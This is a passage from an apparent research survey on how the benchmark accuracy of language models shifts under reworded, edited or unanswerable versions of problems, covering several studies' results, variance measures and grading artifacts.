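*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) includes a control that separates errors due to recall from errors due to inability. The paper makes each of 97 well-known puzzles trivial with a small edit. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. They can never all become the same color. With 15 purple instead of 13 they can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

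For 64 of the puzzles, the researchers also wrote a version with the same easy logic in an unfamiliar setting. In one, the chameleons became fans of three football teams who switch allegiance when they meet. The models did well on the original puzzles and badly on the trivial versions, but every model did better on the trivial versions when the setting was unfamiliar. So the models could often handle the easy logic, and at least part of their failure came from the resemblance to a famous puzzle.

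Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, found larger effects with 158 pairs of short problems in Chinese, most of them at elementary-school level. In one pair, two cars start 300 km apart and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. The modified version has them driving away from each other, so they never meet. The Chinese phrases for the two directions differ by one character. OpenAI's o1 scored 86.08% on the original problems and 29.87% on the modified ones, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.46% to 22.66%. Long reasoning made little difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 25.06% on the modified problems with it and 26.83% without it.

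The 32 modified problems that have no solution can't explain the whole drop. Even if R1 failed all 32, it would have solved only about 28% of the other 126.

A model might also take an odd condition for a typo and answer the question it thinks the user meant. Yan and colleagues tested this by adding a line that guaranteed the problem was correct and told the model to follow it literally. On the modified problems, o1's score rose to 41.01% and R1's to only 26.33%, so assumed typos explain some of o1's errors but few of R1's. The same line cut Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.90% to 44.43%. The researchers found that models often became too strict about wording, for example by disputing the definition of "fairness" when asked whether a game was fair.

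These problems have unusual answers, and some resemble trick questions. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses more conventional material, 279 of the hardest competition problems in the MATH collection. Mathematically trained annotators made two small edits to each problem. Both edits changed the answer, but only one required a new method of solution.

| Model | Original (%) | New answer, same method (%) | New answer, new method (%) |
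|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.27 | 94.98 | 78.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.47 | 91.04 | 78.14 |
| GPT-4o | 67.03 | 62.01 | 39.43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.52 | 58.42 | 38.71 |

The two reasoning models, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, lost almost nothing when the old method still worked, so they were clearly not just repeating memorized answers. The larger losses on problems that need a new method are harder to interpret because those problems are also more difficult. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed 40% of them to memorization, meaning the model applied the original technique or assumed the original conditions. With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

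In one of their examples, three presenters are chosen at random from ten people at a round table, and the chance that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the edited problem, the presenters are chosen in order, and the task is to find the chance that the second sits next to both the first and the third. Of the $10 \times 9 \times 8 = 720$ ordered choices, 20 meet this condition, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

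It is possible to write down a changed condition correctly and then solve the familiar problem anyway. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, call this reasoning rigidity. In one of their puzzles a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows, but a reasoning model reinterpreted the phrase as "temporarily infertile" and produced the Fibonacci sequence. To separate rigidity from misreading, they had another language model judge whether the opening paragraphs of each chain of thought reflected the stated conditions. If $p_k$ is 1 when they did and 0 when they didn't, and $c_k$ is 1 when the final answer was correct, then accuracy among the runs that took in the conditions is

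$$\frac{\sum_k p_k c_k}{\sum_k p_k}$$

On 34 modified AIME problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B recognized the modified conditions in 82% of runs, compared with 76% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the ordinary model used as its baseline. In the runs where they recognized the conditions, QwQ answered correctly 49% of the time and the baseline 59%. The published margins of error are about 7 and 8 points, so this gap is only a hint that long reasoning can lead a model to revert to a familiar solution.

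The models in all these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may score much better.

### Questions that no longer have an answer

An edit can also make a question unanswerable. The correct response is then to say so, and the responsiveness condition covers this case if "no answer" counts as a possible value of $a(q)$. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) tests both invariance and this kind of responsiveness. It edits the 100 grade-school problems behind GSM-Symbolic without changing their numbers. After automatic checks, 4,473 edited problems remained. Golsefid treats 4,084 of them as having the original answer and 389 as having none.

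The main measure, stability, gives more weight to heavier edits. If $s_i$ is the score on test $i$ and $m_i$ is the share of the text that changed, measured by character, then

$$\text{Stability} = \frac{\sum_i s_i m_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

For problems with a numerical answer, $s_i$ is 1 or 0. For unanswerable problems, GPT-4o-mini graded how clearly the response recognized what was wrong, with partial credit for expressing uncertainty.

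| Test | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited problems (plain accuracy) | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
| Paraphrase | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.685 |
| Typos and other noise | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.853 | 0.472 |
| Formatting | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.812 | 0.732 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.683 | 0.729 |
| Extra background | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.648 | 0.776 |
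| Conflicting instructions | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.692 | 0.561 |
| Unanswerable questions | 0.695 | 0.662 | 0.709 | 0.768 |

The reasoning model, o4-mini, did best on every kind of edit that left the question answerable. Paraphrasing lowered each of the four models' scores by less than 4 points. The ranking was very different on unanswerable questions, where the small open model Phi4-mini did best despite being by far the weakest on the unedited problems.

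Most of that difference comes from impossible premises. All four models flagged at least 92% of questions that lacked essential information. They flagged 78–90% of questions that cited fabricated evidence, 36–74% of those about values nobody could know yet, and 33–67% of those about invented entities. But o4-mini, Gemini and GPT-4o-mini flagged only 7–8% of questions with impossible premises, and usually did the arithmetic and returned a number. Phi4-mini flagged 47%.

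The prompt told models to return a final numerical answer, which may have discouraged them from objecting. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same models objected readily when information was missing. Phi4-mini may have led because it hedges more in general, rather than because it recognizes problems better, and its refusal rate on answerable questions would help show which. The grading is another weakness, because the grader, GPT-4o-mini, was also one of the models tested, and Golsefid did not compare its grades with human ones.

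The conflicting instructions are a borderline case. These edits append directives ranging from a mild suggestion to a fake administrator's command, and Golsefid counts the original answer as correct throughout. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell below 80% of its baseline at the second of five levels, Phi4-mini's at the fourth, and the other two models' only at the fifth. But a user who explicitly overrides a question has arguably asked a different one, so in some of these "failures" the model may be doing what the user asked.

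### Whether invariance costs responsiveness

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, argued that training image classifiers for invariance can make them excessively invariant. A common defense against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail, trains the classifier to give the same label to every image within some distance $\varepsilon$ of a training image. But those images can include some that deserve a different label. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5, and excessively invariant models still labeled it 3.

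In their argument, a distance is aligned if every image with the same true label as $x$ is closer to $x$ than any image with a different label. Pixel distance is not aligned, so for some $x$, an image $x_1$ with the same label is farther away than an image $x_2$ with a different label. If $\varepsilon$ is too small to reach $x_2$, it doesn't reach $x_1$ either, and the classifier may still get $x_1$ wrong. If $\varepsilon$ is large enough to cover $x_1$, it also covers $x_2$, and training pushes the classifier toward the wrong label for $x_2$. No choice of $\varepsilon$ fixes both problems. An aligned distance would, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had one could give each image the label of its nearest labeled neighbor.

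The researchers also broke a defense that was mathematically guaranteed to keep a digit classifier at least 87% accurate under any change up to a fixed size. The classifier agreed with human labels on 63% of the 100 digits that their program altered within that limit, and on 12% of the 50 that a researcher altered by hand. The proof was valid, but it assumed that the original label stayed correct after the change.

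Distance between texts has the same flaw. In the fruit example, the edit changes one word and the paraphrase changes most of the sentence, so any neighborhood wide enough to include the paraphrase also includes the edit.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested the trade-off on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that they trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A synonym attack succeeds if it changes the model's judgment when it shouldn't. An antonym attack succeeds if the judgment stays the same when it should change. Chen and colleagues first trained the models to ignore synonym swaps. They then tried a method that uses both kinds of swap, adding this penalty to the ordinary training objective:

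$$\alpha\, d(x, x_{\text{syn}}) + \beta \max\big(0,\ m - d(x, x_{\text{ant}})\big)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the model's internal representations of two inputs, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each term. The penalty pulls the synonym version toward the original and pushes the antonym version away until it is at least $m$ from the original.

| Training | BERT: synonym attacks that succeed | BERT: antonym attacks that succeed | RoBERTa: synonym attacks that succeed | RoBERTa: antonym attacks that succeed |
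|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37% | 57% | 31% | 56% |
| Synonyms only | 11% | 63% | 10% | 67% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 27% | 35% | 27% | 39% |

The trade-off carries over to text when training rewards only invariance. Training on both kinds of swap made both attacks less successful than they were against ordinary models, so the trade-off isn't strict. But that method gave up much of the protection against synonym swaps.

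Developers can train language models on a list of specific rewrites instead of every input within a fixed distance. This avoids the trade-off only if the rewrites preserve meaning. Thomas and Thomas audited 15 paraphrases of one type in their own dataset and found that 47% were semantically incorrect. A model trained to give the same answer to an incorrect paraphrase as to the original would learn to ignore changes in meaning.

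There is some evidence that training can make large language models less sensitive to irrelevant differences between prompts while they still respond to relevant ones. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) used matched pairs of prompts that differed in a demographic detail and computed the reward at the group level. Standard reinforcement learning had widened the gap in response quality between demographic groups. The paired method narrowed it without lowering overall quality, and the models still adapted their responses when the detail was relevant. However, a demographic detail is easier to isolate than the wording of a mathematics problem, where almost any word might matter.

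## Measuring sensitivity to wording

Premise 3 of the argument from changed answers is that the rewrites, not chance, cause the changes. To test it, researchers need to know how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same. The choice of measure also matters, because the same answers can look stable by one measure and fragile by another.

### Five measures

Suppose a model answers three questions, each asked in four wordings, and gets one attempt at each prompt. In this table, 1 is a correct answer and 0 an incorrect one.

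| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 67% | 67% | 33% | 33% | 50% |

Mean accuracy, the average over all the wordings, is 50% here. It shows how well the model does on a typical wording, but not how much its accuracy depends on the wording.

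Spread is the variation in accuracy from one wording to another. Researchers report it as the range, which is 33 points here, or as the standard deviation, which is 17 points. Spread misses changes that cancel out. If a model solved one of two questions only in wording 1 and the other only in wording 2, its accuracy would be 50% in both wordings and the spread would be zero, even though the result on each question changed.

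The flip rate does count these changes. It is the share of rewrites on which the model's result (right or wrong) differs from its result on the original wording. If wording 1 is the original, two of the nine rewrites in the table flip the result, so the flip rate is 22%.

Worst-case accuracy is the share of questions that the model solves in every wording. If $Y_{ij}$ is the result for question $i$ in wording $j$, and there are $n$ questions, then

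$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_j Y_{ij}$$

In the example, $W$ is 33% because the model answers only question A correctly under all four wordings. Best-case accuracy, which uses the maximum instead of the minimum, is 67%. Adding wordings can lower worst-case accuracy but never raise it, so two worst-case figures are comparable only if they come from similar numbers of wordings.

None of these four measures separates wording from chance. The fifth does, but it requires several runs of each prompt with different seeds, which are the numbers that start a computer's random number generator. Let $s_{\text{seed}}$ be the standard deviation of accuracy between runs of the same wording. Average the $K$ runs for each wording, and let $s_{\text{prompt}}$ be the standard deviation of those averages. Even if wording has no effect, $s_{\text{prompt}}$ will be about $s_{\text{seed}}/\sqrt{K}$, because some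 chance variation survives the averaging. The ratio

$$F = \frac{K\, s_{\text{prompt}}^2}{s_{\text{seed}}^2}$$

is therefore close to 1 when wording makes no difference, and well above 1 when it does. If runs of the same wording differ by 2 points and there are eight runs per wording, chance alone would make the averages differ by about 0.7 points. A standard deviation of 0.7 between wordings would then be no evidence of sensitivity, while one of 2 points would give $F = 8$.

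### Splitting the variance

The researchers behind *Brittlebench* use variance to separate questions that are hard in every wording from questions whose results depend on the wording. Let $p_i$ be the share of wordings in which the model solves question $i$, and let $m$ be its mean accuracy. Each result's distance from the mean has two parts:

$$Y_{ij} - m = (p_i - m) + (Y_{ij} - p_i)$$

Square both sides and average over all questions and wordings. The cross term disappears because the differences $Y_{ij} - p_i$ add up to zero for each question. Since every result is 0 or 1, the total variance is $m(1-m)$, and

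$$m(1-m) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - m)^2}_{\text{item part}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{prompt part}}$$

In the example $m$ is 0.5, so the total is 0.25. The item part is $(0.25 + 0 + 0.25)/3 = 0.167$. Only question B contributes to the prompt part, which is $0.25/3 = 0.083$. The brittleness score is the prompt part divided by the total, or one third.

This score depends heavily on the model's accuracy. Suppose two models each solve 2 questions out of 100 in exactly half of the wordings. The first always solves the other 98, so its total variance is 0.0099, its prompt part is 0.005 and its brittleness score is 51%. The second always solves 50 of the other 98 and never solves the remaining 48. Its prompt part is also 0.005, but its total variance is 0.25, so its score is 2%. The two models are equally unstable, so a high score may only mean that the benchmark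 is easy for the model.

A single run per prompt causes a further problem. If $r_{ij}$ is the model's solve rate on question $i$ in wording $j$, and $\bar r_i$ is the average of those rates over the wordings, the variance has three parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}_i(\bar r_i) + \text{E}_i\big[\text{Var}_j(r_{ij})\big] + \text{E}_{ij}\big[r_{ij}(1-r_{ij})\big]$$

The last part is chance. If the model always solves question B in wordings 1 and 2 and never in wordings 3 and 4, the prompt part is 0.083 and the chance part is zero. If it instead solves B half the time in any wording, the prompt part is zero and the chance part is 0.083. A single run could produce the row 1, 1, 0, 0 in either case.

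*Brittlebench* ran each prompt once and acknowledges that it can't separate variation due to the prompt from chance variation. It assumes that chance variation was negligible because the models' output was nearly deterministic, but it describes its estimate for the prompt as an upper bound, especially for commercial models. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how far the true figure lies below that bound.

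### What *Brittlebench* found

The team applied 15 kinds of prompt change to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows accuracy on the unaltered prompts and the points lost under the most damaging change in each group. Padding means adding spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at both ends of the prompt. Additions include personas and emotional phrases.

| Model | Unaltered (%) | Typos and other word changes | Padding | Additions | Paraphrase |
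|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | none |

Paraphrasing, the change closest to ordinary rewording, did little harm to any of these models except GPT-5. It raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 2 to 3 points. The researchers suggest that paraphrases written by a language model may standardize the text and so make it easier to read. The loss of 21.6 points came from putting five quotation marks before and after the prompt.

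Oddly, ten of the 15 changes lowered GPT-5's score by similar amounts, between 3.5 and 5.7 points, although they include things as different as a paraphrase, a persona and extra spaces around punctuation. The extra spaces lowered Claude's score by 0.2 points. Random variation in individual answers can't easily explain GPT-5's losses, because it should mostly cancel out over the benchmarks' thousands of questions. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning may do slightly worse on almost any altered text, or something other than the text may have differed between the runs. Repeating the unaltered prompts alongside the altered ones would have tested the second explanation. In either case, the figures don't measure GPT-5 with its normal amount of reasoning.

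Brittleness scores were about one half for most of the open models and above one quarter for the two commercial ones. For a model with 75% accuracy, a quarter of the variance is 0.047, the same as if it solved 19% of the questions in exactly half of the wordings and its results on the rest never changed. Average accuracy still changed by only a few points under most edits, because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

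The scores also differed by benchmark. The prompt part accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers attribute this to saturation, meaning the models are now about equally good at the content and differ mainly in how well they handle altered text. However, the score depends on accuracy, which could produce a similar result.

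A single change also altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Some of these models score so closely that a very small change could make them swap places. For example, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B are less than 2 points apart on average.

### Best and worst cases in BenchDrift

BenchDrift reports much larger figures. Thakur and colleagues tested eight open models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MMLU and MATH-Hard. Each problem had about 20 rewrites on average. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the average gap between best-case and worst-case accuracy was 74.7 percentage points.

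| Model | Original wording, GSM8K (%) | Worst case (%) | Best case (%) | Share of originally correct answers lost in at least one rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 99.0 | 60% |
| Phi-4 | 93.4 | 38.2 | 99.2 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.6 | 27.6 | 98.2 | 68% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 86.2 | 15.2 | 98.2 | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.6 | 18.8 | 97.4 | 77% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.4 | 2.8 | 91.2 | 94% |
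| Qwen3-8B | 48.0 | 4.4 | 88.8 | 91% |
| Granite-34B-Code | 48.0 | 1.4 | 88.6 | 97% |

The worst case uses the most damaging rewrite of each problem, chosen after the results are known. The kind of rewrite may differ from problem to problem, so Phi-4's worst-case score of 38% does not show that any single kind of rewrite lowers its accuracy that far. The gap between best and worst case is the share of problems that the model got right in at least one wording and wrong in at least one other. An average gap of 74.7 points therefore means that this happened on about three quarters of the problems.

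Small failure rates can produce such figures. Suppose a model solves every problem with probability 0.95 in any wording, so that wording has no effect. With 20 rewrites and the original, it has to succeed 21 times in a row, and the chance of that is

$$0.95^{21} = 34\%$$

This is close to Phi-4's 38.2%, but the result depends on the number of rewrites. The average of 20 covers all three benchmarks, and GSM8K problems had fewer rewrites than MMLU questions. One of the paper's analyses uses roughly 13 per problem. For the original and 13 rewrites, a solve rate of 0.934, Phi-4's accuracy on the original wording, gives $0.934^{14} = 38\%$.

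The calculation doesn't prove that chance explains the result, because it assumes that all problems are equally hard, and real failures tend to cluster on the hard ones. If Phi-4 failed the same 6.6% of problems in every wording, its worst-case accuracy would be 93.4%. Mean accuracy over all the rewrites would help show whether the rewrites were harder on average or occasional failures were spread across many problems, but the main results don't include it.

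Faulty rewrites also lower worst-case accuracy. With 20 rewrites per problem and 2% of them invalid, even a perfect model would score only about 67%.

The best case has the opposite flaw, because lucky guesses can inflate it. MMLU questions have four options, so someone who guesses at random 21 times on one question has a 99.8% chance of being right at least once. All eight models had best-case scores between 89.6% and 97.0%, below what pure guessing would give. On multiple-choice questions, a change from wrong to right may be only a lucky guess rather than the hidden capability that Thakur and colleagues describe.

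They also conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording, because strong models lose far more correct answers than they gain. Much of this follows from the starting scores, since a model at 94.8% can gain at most 5.2 points and a model at 9% can lose at most 9. For GSM8K, the last column of the table supports the opposite conclusion. The two strongest models lost about 60% of their originally correct answers in at least one rewrite, and the three weakest lost more than 90%.

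Comparing kinds of rewrite gives better evidence for premise 3. Turning a problem into a series of questions made 48.9% of correct answers wrong, while adding whitespace made 11.7% wrong. If these changes were pure chance, every kind of rewrite would affect about the same share of answers. The most damaging kinds were also largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. But the results would also be similar across models if some kinds of rewrite were often faulty, and the printed example of the most damaging kind may have been unanswerable.

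### What temperature zero removes

Thakur and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token. They argue that this removes sampling noise, so the flips they report can't come from variation between repeated runs.

This is largely right, but small differences between runs can remain. Computers round when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can depend on the hardware and on how many requests a server is handling. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of its output.

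Temperature zero also doesn't make the model more certain of its answer. Suppose a question has a single-token answer, and rewording the question lowers the right token's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 and raises the wrong token's from 0.49 to 0.51. With sampling, the solve rate falls only from 51% to 49%, but at temperature zero the answer changes from right to wrong. A fall from 99% to 1% would produce the same result, so a flip at temperature zero doesn't show how much the wording mattered.

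The rewrite caused the flip in the narrow sense that the same model would have given its old answer to the old prompt, but almost any other change to the prompt might have flipped the answer too. Adding whitespace broke 11.7% of answers, which serves as a rough control. This suggests that part of the damage from larger rewrites comes from a general instability that has little to do with their wording.

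Thakur and colleagues also measured confidence as the average probability that a model gave to the tokens in its original response. Rewrites made 38.1% of correct answers wrong when this average was below 0.85, and 18.5% when it was at least 0.95. Near-ties between tokens may therefore explain some of the flips, including some in the high-confidence group, since a long response can have a high average and still contain one uncertain step that determines the answer.

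A direct control would be to sample the original prompt 21 times and count the problems the model solves every time. The imaginary model with a solve rate of 0.95 would also score 34% on this test. If a real model did much better on 21 repeats than on 21 wordings at the same temperature, the difference would be due to the rewrites.

### Averaging over repeated runs

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's technical report on an open reasoning model, measures sensitivity to wording as the standard deviation of average scores across prompts, in percentage points. The researchers wrote a set of prompts for each benchmark and averaged each prompt's scores over eight seeds.

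| Benchmark | Nemotron 3 Nano | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.42 | 0.59 | 1.91 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.41 | 0.31 | 1.46 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.77 | 0.51 | 1.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.02 |

Every figure is below 2 points, and some may be mostly due to chance. With $n$ questions and $K$ runs, the remaining chance variation in an average $m$ is at most $\sqrt{m(1-m)/(nK)}$. If NVIDIA used the most widely used version of GPQA, which has 198 questions, chance could account for up to about 1.1 points. That is more than the figures for Nemotron and Qwen3 but less than the 1.91 for GPT-OSS-20B. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has about 12,000 questions, so chance could account for only about 0.13 points. All three models' figures on MMLU-Pro are higher than that, so the prompts had a real but small effect.

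GPT-OSS-20B is also one of the models in BenchDrift, where its worst-case accuracy on GSM8K is 56.8 points below its accuracy on the original wording. Both results can be correct, because NVIDIA varied the instructions around each problem, the problem's position in the prompt and the required answer format, while BenchDrift rewrites the problem itself. The standard deviation of average scores also leaves out changes that cancel out across problems, whereas worst-case accuracy counts a problem as wrong if the model fails it even once.

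NVIDIA's figures are therefore good evidence that a benchmark score need not depend much on the instructions, but weak evidence about individual answers or paraphrased problems. NVIDIA trained Nemotron on varied prompts and formats to reduce its sensitivity, so its stability may not be typical, although Qwen3 was about as stable.

### Errors in reading the answer

Measured accuracy can also change because of the program that reads the answer. In *Flaw or Artifact*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that this explains much of the sensitivity earlier studies reported. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and graded the same tasks in two ways.

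One way to score the answers was to use the usual automatic rules. For multiple-choice questions, these rules take the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer, without having the model write a full response. If a template leads the model to begin with a phrase such as "The correct answer is", the probabilities of the options at that point may poorly predict which one it would eventually choose. The other way was to let the model respond freely and have a second language model judge whether the response matched the correct answer.

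The difference was large for Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, on a set of school science questions called ARC-Challenge. Under the automatic rules, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, but this is probably a typo for 1.7, because twelve scores with a range of 17 would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points.) The judge also made rankings of the same four models more stable, raising the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

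The grading program for the MATH competition problems could recognize equivalent mathematical expressions, and rankings were about equally stable with the program (0.959) and with the language model judge (0.965). The problem is therefore bad grading rules, and a language model is only one way to replace them. Mathematics studies that already use a careful answer checker have less to gain from a judge.

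Hua and colleagues also had people grade answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. They conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness, but their figures support a weaker claim, that average scores were stable while many individual results changed. The result was the same under every template for 73% of questions overall, with 86% on ARC-Challenge, 68% on MATH and 52% on GPQA. Even with human grading, nearly a third of the MATH questions changed between right and wrong at least once. Gemma-2 had a tiny standard deviation on ARC-Challenge, although its results changed on 14% of the questions graded there.

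None of the seven models was a reasoning model, and the templates changed the instructions and answer format rather than the problems. Like NVIDIA's figures, the results don't show how paraphrasing the problems affects performance.

Judges can be sensitive to wording too. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared pairs of responses to 10 questions under two judging prompts with the same meaning. GPT-4o-mini chose the same response under both prompts for 8 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so for 7. This is a very small sample, and one of the prompts also added step-by-step instructions. Choosing the better of two responses is also harder than checking a response against a known answer. When Hua and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their checker instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, each tested model's average accuracy on ARC-Challenge changed by less than 1 point.

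A stronger objection is that large effects remain when a language model grades the answers. Thakur and colleagues used a judge that accepts "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as the same answer, and still found flips on most problems. Misread answers can't easily explain all of those. But Qwen3-8B's baseline scores are suspicious, because it did much worse than Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems (48% against 82.6%) but better on MATH-Hard (38% against 26%). Qwen3-8B may have reached its output limit before finishing some answers, in which case its flips would partly reflect the length of its responses.

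*Brittlebench* has similar warning signs. Its grading program accepts a multiple-choice answer only if the model puts it between two specified tags. When the prompt included worked examples, adding quotation marks at both ends cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%. Most of the questions have four or five options, so guessing would score about 20–25%. The much lower score suggests the program often found no answer to grade.

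The GSM8K results raise the same doubt. Qwen3-32B scored only 65.1% on the unaltered problems and 20.5% with padding, and the researchers attribute the drop to unstable reasoning. But NVIDIA measured 89.0% on GSM8K for an untuned Qwen3 model of similar size, with eight worked examples in the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 53.8% to 65.6% when the prompt gained extra material such as a persona. Such material should not improve arithmetic, but it may have made the model more likely to give its answer in the expected form. Reading a sample of the failed responses would show whether the failures came from reasoning or answer format.

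Whether a badly formatted answer counts as a failure depends on the claim being tested. If another program has to read the answer, a missing tag breaks the system even if the reasoning was good. But a missing tag is not evidence that the model misunderstood the problem.

### How many rewrites are enough

Suppose a model solves a problem in all 60 randomly chosen rewrites. If a share $f$ of possible rewrites would make it fail, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-f)^{60}$. This drops below 5% when

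$$f > 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%$$

With 95% confidence, then, the model fails on fewer than about 5% of rewrites. In general, no failures in $N$ tests gives an upper bound of about $3/N$ on the failure rate. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 rewrites, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The bound applies only to rewrites from the same source as the tested ones. If GPT-4o wrote all 60, the result is weak evidence about prompts from hurried users who leave out words. The bound also doesn't measure how the model does on the worst rewrite. A model that fails on 1% of rewrites has a 55% chance of passing all 60 tests, and someone looking for a wording that makes it fail could still find one.

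Testing only a few rewrites can miss many of the problems where rewording changes the result. In BenchDrift's analysis with roughly 13 rewrites per problem, 67.2% of problems had at least one flip. One randomly chosen rewrite found 30% of those problems, five found 74% and ten found 93%. These percentages have to reach 100% at the full set, because they count only the problems that the full set found. Thakur and colleagues note that each added rewrite finds fewer new problems well before the full set, but the results can't show how many more problems would flip with 50 or 100 rewrites.

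Finding the worst rewrite requires a deliberate search, for example with a model trained with rewards for writing versions that other models fail. One failure on a valid rewrite proves that the model isn't invariant to wording. But the search selects for failures, so its success rate doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would run into them.

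## Whether reasoning makes models less sensitive

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens between the question and the answer. It can use them to correct a misreading of the question, but it may instead build a long, careful solution on that misreading.

### How extra steps could help or hurt

Many chains of thought begin by restating the problem. For the cake problem, a model might write "2 large or 35 small cakes per helper per hour, 3 hours, 20 large and 700 small needed". It could write this line for either wording and then continue from nearly the same text. The original prompt still influences every later token, but the solution can rely mostly on the restatement. The model can also check its work and fix mistakes.

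There is evidence that training models to reason makes them better at finding mistakes. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, had models look for the first wrong step in flawed solutions. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B found it in 77% of logical deduction problems and 51% of word-sorting problems, while the ordinary version found it in 57% and 3%. On arithmetic and on tracking shuffled objects, the two versions scored within a percentage point of each other. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that the benefit for recovery also depended on the task. Reasoning models recovered two to three times as often as ordinary ones on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and on MMLU-Pro, but less well on LogiQA2, a test of logic.

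The argument against is that checking the arithmetic doesn't catch a misread question. Suppose helpers must make 20 large cakes and 700 small ones in 3 hours, and each can make "either 2 large cakes or 35 small ones an hour". A model that reads this as 2 large cakes *and* 35 small ones would find that the large cakes need 20/6 = 3.3 helpers and the small ones 700/105 = 6.7, and conclude that 7 helpers can make both. The arithmetic is correct, so the model has to reread the question to find the error.

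Later reasoning steps may also do little to change an early decision. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that when four reasoning models considered whether to refuse a request, most of their thinking completed a decision already evident near the start. However, deciding whether to refuse takes less reasoning than solving a mathematics problem, and some requests are clear enough to judge immediately.

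Wording can affect how much a model checks its work. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that starting the chain of thought with "Okay" or "Alright" led models trained on other reasoning models' output to write longer solutions, check more and do better in mathematics. The models' choice of strategy was also correlated with irrelevant words instead of the structure of the problem. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on the MATH-500 problems, first on their own and then as part of a long input. The long input cut the model's reasoning by 53%, from 8,003 tokens to 3,762, but shortened its response by only 19% when thinking was switched off.

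A simple model shows what has to be true for reasoning to help. Let $m$ be the chance that a wording sets the model on a wrong course, $c$ the chance that later steps correct it, and $b$ the chance that later steps spoil a solution that was on course. The error rate is

$$m(1-c) + (1-m)\,b = b + m(1-b-c)$$

If two wordings have different values $m_1$ and $m_2$, their error rates differ by

$$(m_2 - m_1)(1 - b - c)$$

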